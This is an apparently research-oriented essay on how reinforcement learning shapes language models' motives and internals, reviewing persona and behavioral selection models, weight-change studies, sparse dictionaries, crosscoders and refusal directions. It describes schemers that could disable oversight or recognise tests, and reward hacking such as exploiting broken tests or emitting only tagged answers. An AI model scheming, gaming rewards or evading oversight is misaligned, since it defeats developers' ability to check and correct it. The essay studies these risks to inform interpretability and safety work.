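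Critics think that the persona picture will completely fail under heavy RL. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that weak RL may look like selecting a persona, but points out that strong RL can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, which wouldn't happen if RL only chose between human-like characters. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example, although many people also mix languages. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that pretraining text contains no real superintelligent characters, so a model that RL makes superintelligent would have to extrapolate beyond every persona it knows. A commenter replied that training is gradual, so the traits it strengthens along the way should mostly persist. That seems right as long as the reward keeps favouring those traits.

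### Selecting whatever earns reward

Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025. It starts from the training process, whereas the persona selection model starts from the text. If a pattern inside an AI model leads to actions that earn reward, training strengthens the pattern and makes it more likely to remain when people use the model. Predicting a model's motives therefore means asking which motives would lead to behaviour that training rewards.

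Unfortunately, a lot of motives would. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several kinds:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and does well in training because this will get it deployed and give it power later.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower habits, such as flattering users and writing code that works only on the known test cases, each of which happened to earn reward.

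All of these would cheat on a coding test if cheating were rewarded, so the training record looks the same for each. After deployment they could act very differently. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't carry out a plan unlike anything it had practised. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for the goals that fit the rewards a model received.

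Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three versions of the desire for reward: a model may want a high reward for the current task, want training to reinforce each separate action, or just want to be deployed. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, Anders argues that RL favours models that care only about reward on the current task, but that what a model learned before RL may favour longer-term aims. Anders thinks it isn't obvious which influence will be stronger.

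The reweighting formula helps to show how this theory fits with the persona selection model. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has one motive m across all its tasks, that P0(m) is the probability of that motive before RL, and that R(m) is the average reward it earns. The formula becomes

P*(m) ∝ P0(m)·exp(R(m)/β)

The persona selection model is mainly about P0, and the behavioral selection model is mainly about R. Suppose a base model acts as a conscientious programmer with probability 0.9 and as a score-chaser with probability 0.1. If the tests are accurate, both always earn full reward, and RL leaves the ratio at nine to one. If one test in ten is broken in a way that only the score-chaser will exploit, the programmer's average reward is 0.9 and the score-chaser's is 1. The score-chaser's share then rises from 10% to 23% if β is 0.1, and to 99.96% if β is 0.01. A schemer that exploited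 the same broken tests would gain by the same factor as the score-chaser, so further RL on those tasks would not change the ratio between the two.

So weak RL should leave a model's motives mostly to pretraining, and heavy RL should make small flaws in the reward matter more and more. But neither theory explains everything. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations.

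### Why motives from RL might be harder to read

Researchers can label a feature for ambition or resentment by reading the texts that activate it, because many writers have described those motives. If RL builds a motive around the quirks of one company's grader, no text describes it, and there may be no good word for it. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* compares the problem to describing an author's style, where one can list the habits but it is hard to put into words how they interact. A model's flattery might combine a desire for approval with obedience and uncertainty in a way that the label "flattery" mostly fails to describe.

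Another worry is that a motive from agentic training could be spread over thousands of steps. Cohen and colleagues note that the total divergence between two models is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. If the 6.4 nats from the earlier example were spread evenly over a run of 10,000 tokens, each token would contribute 0.00064 nats. The model's behaviour over the whole task could change completely while its choice of each token hardly changed, so a probe that looks at one token at a time might never detect the motive. This argument seems weaker than the one about labels, because a motive could be clearly present in the activations even when it rarely affects the next token, and researchers can average a probe's scores over a whole run.

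The hardest problem is still that several motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the training record can't supply the labelled examples a probe would need to tell schemers from score-chasers. Researchers would have to construct situations in which the motives lead to different actions, and a capable schemer might recognise these as tests.

Supervised fine-tuning data can also fit several motives, as the examples of insecure code fit malice and incompetence, among others. But the developer chooses the text that the model imitates and can read it before training. In RL the model finds its own way to get the reward, and the developer may not know how it did so.

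### Why they might be no harder

RL starts with a network that can already represent deception, ambition and many other human traits. Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to reuse these representations because this is easier than building new ones. If so, researchers can use pretraining text to find the relevant features, and those features should be active when the motive affects behaviour. Marks and colleagues also caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding reuse because it is what their tools can detect.

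Researchers can also run the same prompt through the checkpoints from before and after RL and look only at what changed. They can't do this for a motive that came from pretraining, because pretraining starts from random weights. Under a cap, one base model might stay in use for years, which would make the comparison even more useful. The developer also knows what it rewarded, so it has a short list of motives to look for.

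But a comparison can detect a change without explaining it. If RL strengthened an existing motive, the comparison might show only that a familiar feature had become slightly more active, alongside thousands of other features that changed because the model got better at mathematics.

Ord's limit of one bit per pass-or-fail attempt does not rule out the motives that worry people most, because those motives are simple. "Get the highest score" takes very few bits to specify. Over a run of R1-Zero's size, the limit allows at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte and might seem too little to create a complicated motive.

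On balance, the arguments for reuse and comparison give good reason to expect that researchers can read many of the concepts an RL-trained model uses. They give much less reason to expect that researchers can identify its motive, because a model that wants to write good code and one that only wants a high score would both need the concept of a passing test. Experiments with planted objectives avoid part of this difficulty, because the experimenters know which motive they tried to train in.

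The table compares the predictions that follow from each view. Marks and colleagues make some of the persona predictions, and the others are inferences from the arguments above. More than one view could be right, for example if selection among personas explains the effects of short RL runs and new motives appear only in long ones.

| View | Frozen dictionaries | Frozen probes | Searches for planted objectives |
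|---|---|---|---|
| RL reweights what the base already does | Old features keep their meaning but become active more or less often, provided the internals change as little as the formula suggests | Keep working, perhaps with a new cutoff | Succeed when the base already showed some of the behaviour |
| Post-training selects a persona | Reconstruct activations well, and old character features explain most new behaviour | Probes for traits such as dishonesty keep working, but may miss deception by switching personas | Succeed when the objective resembles a familiar character trait |
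| Reward selects any motive that earns it | No clear prediction, since a motive could use old features or new ones | Can detect cheating, but can't separate a schemer from a score-chaser without cases where they act differently | Succeed mainly when the tests include such cases |
| Long RL builds new motives | Miss more of the activations as RL continues, or reconstruct them under misleading labels | Keep working for old concepts, but no existing probe covers the new motive | Find an objective less often when long RL planted it than when fine-tuning on text did |

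## What reinforcement learning changes in weights and features

If RL mostly reweights what a base model can already do, it should leave most of the model's internals unchanged. Researchers have tested this by comparing the weights and features of checkpoints from before and after RL. Many found little change, partly because of how they measured it.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after RL and counted the unchanged weights. At least 68.5% of the weights were unchanged in every pair, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 96% in the model that changed least. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

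The team repeated two of its own training runs, freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on every test, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the original RL models. So the frozen weights seem to have contributed very little.

Mukherjee and colleagues think RL leaves most weights unchanged mainly because of its training data. In RL, a model learns from its own outputs, which already have a fairly high probability, so small adjustments are enough. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model on text from other sources. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers also left most of its weights unchanged.

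### What rounding hides

Developers usually run models with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If training changes a weight by less than about 1/256 of its size, rounding to bfloat16 erases the change.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that typical RL updates are too small to change most weights' 16-bit values in a single step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its 16-bit value changes. At a common learning rate for RL, one training step moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient (the optimiser's signal for which way to move a weight) at each step, but rounding left about 99% of the 16-bit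 weights unchanged.

The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the hidden updates add up. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears if training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

The counting rule matters as well. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. That is a tiny difference for a weight of 0.02, but a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a relative tolerance instead, which amounts to checking whether the two 16-bit values are identical. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, kept the fixed tolerance. Two models appear in both papers:

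| Model after RL | Unchanged, by fixed tolerance | Unchanged, by relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Using the stricter count, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. RL still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the original figures were probably too high.

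### A bias that rounding makes easier to see

Separate RL runs change many of the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain why. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other teams had trained from one starting checkpoint, using different data and RL algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. In one matrix, this overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

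Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model itself influences where RL updates the weights. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and a standard decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple patterns, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. The strongest patterns are the matrix's principal directions. Zhu and colleagues report that RL mostly avoids the weights that matter most for these directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. Where RL makes only very small updates, rounding hides them, so weights that RL tends to avoid look as if it never changes them.

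As a check, they rotated a model's weights without changing its outputs. RL runs on the rotated model no longer favoured the same places, as expected if the bias came from how pretraining had arranged the weights.

The rounding dispute matters less for fitting a probe or dictionary today than for predicting what happens if RL continues. An update that disappears in rounding can't affect the activations of the 16-bit model that people use, but as training continues, these updates accumulate until they change the 16-bit weights.

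The share of weights that RL changes does seem to grow with longer training. Wu and colleagues found this in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, even though accuracy went up and down. Zhu and colleagues saw the same growth between steps 240 and 1,200 of their own run. They also examined two models that the ProRL project trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. In these models, 36% and 38% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 46–54% in three other RL models from the same starting checkpoint. ProRL's wider mix of tasks may explain part of the difference.

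Wu and colleagues also compared the directions in which two RL runs from the same checkpoint moved the weights. The two updates were almost perpendicular at nearly every layer, so even if the runs changed many of the same weights, they changed them in different ways. Averaging the two models worsened performance in mathematics. An interpretability tool that still works after one RL run might therefore fail after another run from the same base model.

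### Why a sparse update can have large effects

R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, so even by the original count, RL changed about 94 billion of them. Llama-3.1-8B has less than one-eleventh as many weights in total.

The effect of an update also depends on which weights it changes. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its matrix holds 16.8 million weights. Changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal alters 0.02% of the matrix but can change every output. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank of RL updates was above 99% of the maximum in all four models they tested. RL had changed a minority of the weights, but they were spread out enough that the updates could change the layers' outputs in almost every direction.

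A large change to the weights can also have no effect on a model's answers, as with Zhu and colleagues' rotation. Researchers therefore can't learn much about behaviour, or about whether old tools still work, by counting changed weights. They have to look at the activations to learn more.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

Comparing features across checkpoints is awkward because a dictionary numbers its features arbitrarily. If someone trains one dictionary before RL and another after it, feature 500 in the first has no connection with feature 500 in the second. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) gets round this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track:

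1. Run prompts through the starting model and every saved RL checkpoint, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt.
2. Pool these activations and train one dictionary on all of them.
3. Freeze the dictionary, so that each feature keeps the same direction throughout.
4. Encode each checkpoint's activations with it and compare how active each feature is.

The drift of a feature f is then

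Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) is its average activity in the starting model and ā_f(T) is its average activity at the end of RL. A positive drift means that RL made the feature more active.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already had some post-training. It covered 13 checkpoints, from the start of RL on mathematics problems to step 600. The dictionary had 12,288 features and allowed 32 to be active at once.

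The set of active features changed slowly. Its overlap with the starting set (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either) fell from 1.0 to 0.716. If each set had 32 features, they would still share about 27. Roughly ten features accounted for much of the drift. The drift was largest near the output, where the biggest drift in any feature was 0.060 at layer 27 of 28, compared with 0.013 at layer 6.

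Most of the features that became more active related to layout: paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas, the start of a new step and arithmetic symbols. Features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 training steps. Similar formatting features grew most in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

This fits better with the view that RL reweights old features than with the view that it builds new ones. But the test is weak, because the dictionary's training data included the later checkpoints. The next section examines whether a dictionary from before RL would have done as well.

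### What the steering experiment recovered

A feature might become more active without causing any improvement. To check this, the researchers used steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. At layer 27 of the starting model, they added the directions that RL had amplified. According to the paper's abstract, this recovers about 80% of RL's gain.

The reward in these experiments required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. The researchers therefore scored each response separately on whether it was correct and wrapped, correct in any format, and wrapped at all.

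| Model | Correct and wrapped | Correct in any format | Has a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Model after RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The 80% figure doesn't follow from these results. On the strict score, steering raised accuracy by 14.2 points and RL by 12.5, so steering recovered 114% of the gain. Most of that recovered gain came from formatting the answer correctly. When the score ignored format, RL added only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. In one example, the starting model correctly got 7 but left out the tags, while the RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

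The experiment shows that a few features can reproduce a formatting habit. It provides much less evidence about how RL improves reasoning, because this short run hardly improved reasoning.

The team restarted training with a constant learning rate and continued for 2,000 steps. In this longer run, the model learned the formatting first, and its reasoning improved slowly afterward. Accuracy in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that comparison, and 98.3% of responses had a wrapper.

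The researchers also found a small set of features that seemed to carry out arithmetic. Removing them from an RL-trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But steering the starting model with the arithmetic features recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from RL. These features stayed active as the RL model worked through a problem but faded in the starting model. RL had added a process that unfolds over many tokens, which steering along a fixed direction can't reproduce.

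This kind of change is also hard to see with Fixed-SAE Track's main measurements, which use the last token of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. The dictionary fails to reconstruct about 52% of the variance in the activations, and this share rises to only 54% by the end of RL. A new feature could be in the unreconstructed part. The paper announces a synthetic benchmark for detecting new features but reports no results from it.

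### Dictionaries trained on two models

A crosscoder looks for new features more directly. It is a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, usually one from before some training and one from after it. Both models read the same text. The crosscoder produces one list of feature activities f for the pair, but each feature j has two directions, d_j^A for model A and d_j^B for model B. In the original version, training minimises

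‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing each model's activation. The last term penalizes every active feature in proportion to the length of its two directions. If a feature's direction is long in the later model and has zero length in the earlier one, training appears to have created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features are falsely identified as new. The length penalty causes two problems.

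It can erase a weak feature from one of the models. Suppose a concept has strength 0.5 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and λ is 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs the concept with strength b in the base model, that part of the loss is (0.5 − b)² + b, which is smallest when b is zero. For the chat model, the loss is smallest when the strength is 1.5. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept no direction in the base model, even though the base model represents it.

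The loss is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature adds f(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) to the loss, and a base-model feature and a chat-model feature that are active on the same texts add the same amount together. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this that pointed in the same direction, so one concept appeared in the crosscoder as both lost and newly created.

Their check, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the supposedly new feature that best fits each model's original activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. In the example above, the multiples are 0.5/1.5 and 2/1.5, so the ratio is 0.25. The concept is a quarter as strong in the base model, and chat training strengthened it. A ratio near zero would suggest that the feature is new.

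Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed the check. A different version, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize vector length, largely avoided both problems. It still found some features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. So post-training can add features that the base model lacks, at least by this measure, but fewer than early crosscoders suggested.

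Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained an original-style crosscoder on a reasoning model and its Llama base, and looked for features that make the word "wait" more or less likely. Several of these features affected how the model reasoned, for example by making it start again or express uncertainty. A surprising number of those that suppressed "wait" seemed to belong only to the reasoning model, but Troitskii and colleagues warn that Minder's findings make this classification unreliable.

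A crosscoder with the length penalty finds too many new features, while a dictionary that leaves half the variance unexplained may find too few.

### A feature for calling tools

The most detailed crosscoder study of RL so far is about tool use, so it is closer to agentic training than the mathematics experiments are. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that another team had trained by RL to call tools in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders on the pair. In 36 of these, they reserved some features for each model and shared the rest, so that the crosscoder couldn't use a reserved feature to rebuild the other model's activations.

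When the researchers replaced the RL model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the share of prompts on which the model named a suitable tool rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The share rose with all 48 crosscoders, which is surprising because a reconstruction loses information and should make the model worse. The size of the improvement was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the reconstruction.

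Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder removes noise and keeps what matters for calling tools. But half of the crosscoder's training texts were about tool use, so its reconstructions may instead push any model towards that kind of text. The base model's results give this second explanation some support, because its score rose from 0% to 6.8% when it ran on reconstructed activations, even though it had no tool training. Either way, the crosscoder changed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to explain, so its features may describe the altered model better than the original one.

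Second, one feature seemed to control tool calls. Steering with a single feature reserved for the RL model increased the share of suitable calls by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features for a 70-point increase. The researchers tested each setting on only 40 prompts, picked the best settings afterwards and didn't repeat the test on new prompts, so the true effect is probably smaller.

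The feature responds to the markers that surround a tool call, so it looks more like a template detector than a decision to use a tool. In the paper's example, the model without steering said the request was unclear and asked for details. With steering, it made up a request about splitting a list and called the right tool for it, which counted as a success. Shportko and colleagues say that they measured how readily the model makes tool calls, and that they didn't try to get the best performance from the base model through prompting. A readiness to make tool calls is closer to a motivation than to a skill, but it is very simple and easy to recognise in the text.

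The reserved features didn't hold everything that RL had changed. When the researchers discouraged the crosscoder from using them, some of the information about tools moved into the shared features. Someone who inspected only the reserved features would have missed it.

### Old directions with new uses

Other researchers have asked whether reasoning training builds on directions the base model already had. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. The paper uses a Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

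They had the base model read reasoning texts that the fine-tuned model had written. To get a direction from the base model alone, they averaged its activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted its average activation elsewhere. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding a direction taken from the fine-tuned model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). But neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

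The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. This is a problem for interpretability because a researcher could find and label this direction before fine-tuning and still have no way to know what it would later do. The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking because it was active in many other places. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is only one part of the mechanism. They tested only one model, which DeepSeek had trained without RL.

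In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues directly compared RL with fine-tuning. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair, they used a very small dictionary to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering direction per type to make the base model produce that kind of step.

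To test the directions, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid identifies which type of step the reasoning model is in and adds the matching direction to the base model. If the base model scores 40% and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that scores 70% has recovered 75% of the gap.

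The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the four models trained with RL alone, while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. It recovered about 11% for the four models fine-tuned on R1's output. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base could already perform, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning adds new kinds of steps. This is consistent with Ward's result, since Ward's model was also fine-tuned this way and steering its base didn't produce the new behaviour.

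The 76% is weaker evidence of the base model's ability than it seems, because the reasoning model still controls when each step happens, and timing steps such as checking a result may be most of the skill. All four RL models came from one project and all four fine-tuned models from another, so other differences between the projects could explain some of the gap.

If the conclusion holds, though, it has mixed implications for research under a cap. A model's concepts and procedures might stay readable through a lot of RL. But by this account, RL changes when the model uses its abilities, and a motivation is largely a matter of when. For example, a base model can already write a lie, and after RL researchers would want to know when it does so.

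### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

The studies of features are part of a wider dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reviews both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL makes correct solutions more frequent but doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues (2025), who ran ProRL, found that longer RL training can extend that range.

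There is more evidence that short RL runs draw out existing abilities. For example, the small Qwen model could already solve its 29 new problems before RL, given enough tries. Shao and colleagues (2026), cited in the same paper, found that even spurious rewards can improve a model's accuracy. The model can't have learned mathematics from such rewards, so they must have brought out something it had learned earlier. Prompting can have a similar effect. In one of the paper's own comparisons, a base model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and RL without examples reached 76.0%. On MATH-500, a harder set, RL had an effect that the examples didn't match. Examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

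Work on longer runs suggests instead that reinforcement learning can add abilities the base model lacked. The shortcuts that took Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model beyond what its base could do became common only after thousands of training iterations. Zhu and colleagues found the largest share of changed weights in ProRL, although that doesn't show that those changes caused the new abilities.

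Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If one success is enough, the model "can" solve the problem, though most people who used it would not say so. In mathematics, some of those successes may also be lucky guesses at a numerical answer.

The standard becomes even less useful for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. RL has taught it no new step, but it can now finish a task that nobody would have seen the base model finish.

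So both sides may be right about what they measured. If long reinforcement learning runs mostly recombine parts the model already had, researchers' knowledge of those parts should stay accurate longer than their knowledge of how the model combines them.

### From small models to frontier training

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main exception is R1-Zero, where the only evidence is a count of changed weights. The Fixed-SAE Track run lasted 600 steps, or a few thousand when the team extended it, which is a tiny fraction of the RL used to train a model like Grok 4.

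The difference in training length probably matters more than the difference in size, because several of the measurements were still changing when the experiments ended. The share of changed weights grows with training, and reasoning improves after formatting does. Studies of short runs therefore cover the stage when RL has the least effect, and not the long runs that a cap would encourage.

The tasks are also narrow. Most of the models were trained on mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and the tool-use study involved single calls in a fixed format. Nobody in these studies looked inside a model after RL on tasks with hundreds of actions, where people expect motives such as score-chasing to develop. Many of the experiments also used Qwen models, and the result may depend on a model's pretraining data. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, RL raised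 a base mathematics model's score by 10–15 points when format was ignored, but it raised the scores of versions already trained on instructions only a little.

The same paper describes a small case in which a model learned a trick that ordinary tests would miss. In a run on an expanded set of math problems, the average length of the model's responses to its training prompts fell from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to write only the answer, in the right tags. Its reward stayed high. On other problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features were as active as before, so a researcher who compared the checkpoints only on those problems would have missed the change.

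## Dictionaries fitted to one checkpoint and used on another

Fixed-SAE Track fitted its dictionary on data that included the later checkpoints, so its results can't show whether a dictionary fitted before RL would have been good enough. The direct test is frozen transfer, where a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint is used unchanged on a later one. Researchers have tried this mainly by using base-model dictionaries on the chat models made from those bases. In most of these tests, the dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations nearly as well as the base model's. It is much less certain whether the dictionary's labels still describe what the chat model is doing.

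### Two scores and what they miss

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the activations directly:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.

Researchers also measure how much the errors matter to the model. They replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, let the model continue and record its loss on the next token. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formula for loss recovered:

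(L_zero − L_dict) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the model's normal loss, L_dict is its loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.08 and 10.0, the dictionary recovers 99% of the loss.

Replacing a whole layer with zeros is so destructive that almost any dictionary looks good in comparison. In one of Yeo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary raised the loss on the model's own answers by 42%, from 0.299 to 0.424, but still scored 99% for loss recovered. The score can also exceed 100%. On a set of harmful prompts, one dictionary's reconstructions lowered the loss from 5.646 to 5.365, for a score of 110%. The reconstructions had changed the model's predictions, yet they scored higher than a perfect copy would. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the plain increase in loss as their main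 score, which avoids the first problem, the comparison with zeros.

Neither version of the score is good at detecting damage to rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 1,000 determines whether a chat model refuses, and a single direction controls the outcome. The model normally gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.9. If the dictionary drops the direction, the probability falls to 0.001, and the loss at that token rises from 0.11 to 6.91. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the increase is only 0.007. With the losses in the example above, this lowers the loss recovered by less than 0.1 percentage points. A dictionary could therefore recover 99% of the loss and still remove the model's ability to refuse. FVU can miss the same failure if the direction accounts for little of the variance.

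### From base models to chat models

Kissane and others first tried this kind of transfer in 2024, on Mistral-7B. A dictionary trained on the base model recovered about 99% of the loss in the chat model, as did one trained on the chat model. Both figures exclude the few tokens with abnormally large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. The same test failed on the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual.

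Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on the base model. The loss was almost as low as with dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compared less well. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" old features and adds some new chat features that have little effect on the next token, which would increase the FVU without increasing the loss much.

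This would be encouraging for anyone who wants to understand how a chat model predicts text, but less so for anyone looking for motives, because a motive that rarely affects what the model writes would also have little effect on the average loss.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each dictionary. They then changed the text and the model one at a time. Giving the base model chats instead of web text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the decline therefore came from the change in text rather than further training. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries hardly got worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation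 in Qwen's pretraining data.

Old dictionaries might work on chat models simply because chat training hardly changes the activations. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text. At roughly 13–17% of tokens, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, so they had clearly moved apart. The researchers then used two measures on those tokens:

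- The explained ratio divides the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary has captured some of what chat training changed.
- The intersection ratio divides the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation uses 100 features, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them while reading the same token.

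Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They conclude that chat training recombines old concepts rather than learning new ones. The evidence for recombination is good, but it doesn't rule out new concepts. With an explained ratio of 0.3–0.7, the dictionary's error is about a third to two thirds as large as the change from chat training. Some of that error would exist without chat training, but the error could also contain a new feature. The intersection ratio may also exaggerate the drift, because a tiny change in an activation can replace features that only just make the top 100.

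### The refusal direction

Refusal is a harder test, because researchers already know a direction that controls it. They find it by subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and others, who found that removing this direction stops a chat model from refusing and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. A dictionary useful for safety should represent this direction with a few features that people can understand.

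Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on one small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, using web text for one and chats for the other. On chats, the web-text dictionary recovered 95% of the loss and the chat dictionary recovered 96%. But the web-text dictionary needed more than 32 features to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. Of the three web-text features most important for rebuilding it, one was often active at the end of an assistant's response, and another was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

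Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model. A base dictionary trained on chats rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on web text, so the training text mattered more than the checkpoint for this task. They suspect this is because harmful instructions are rare on the web, even though harmful text is common, and a dictionary with about 32,000 features has no room for such a rare concept. They tested only one very small model, though, and a much larger dictionary might have room for it.

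Yeo and colleagues got a similar result with Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope's base dictionary rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which is about 31 degrees off. After they trained it further on chats, the similarity rose to 0.98, or about 11 degrees off. Both versions recovered 96–99% of the loss on ordinary web text, so someone checking only that score would have had little sign that they differed on refusal.

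Galichin and colleagues asked which old features the chat model uses to refuse. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, and did the same in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features in each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both approximations on the chat model.

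| Features picked from | Similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the approximation | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
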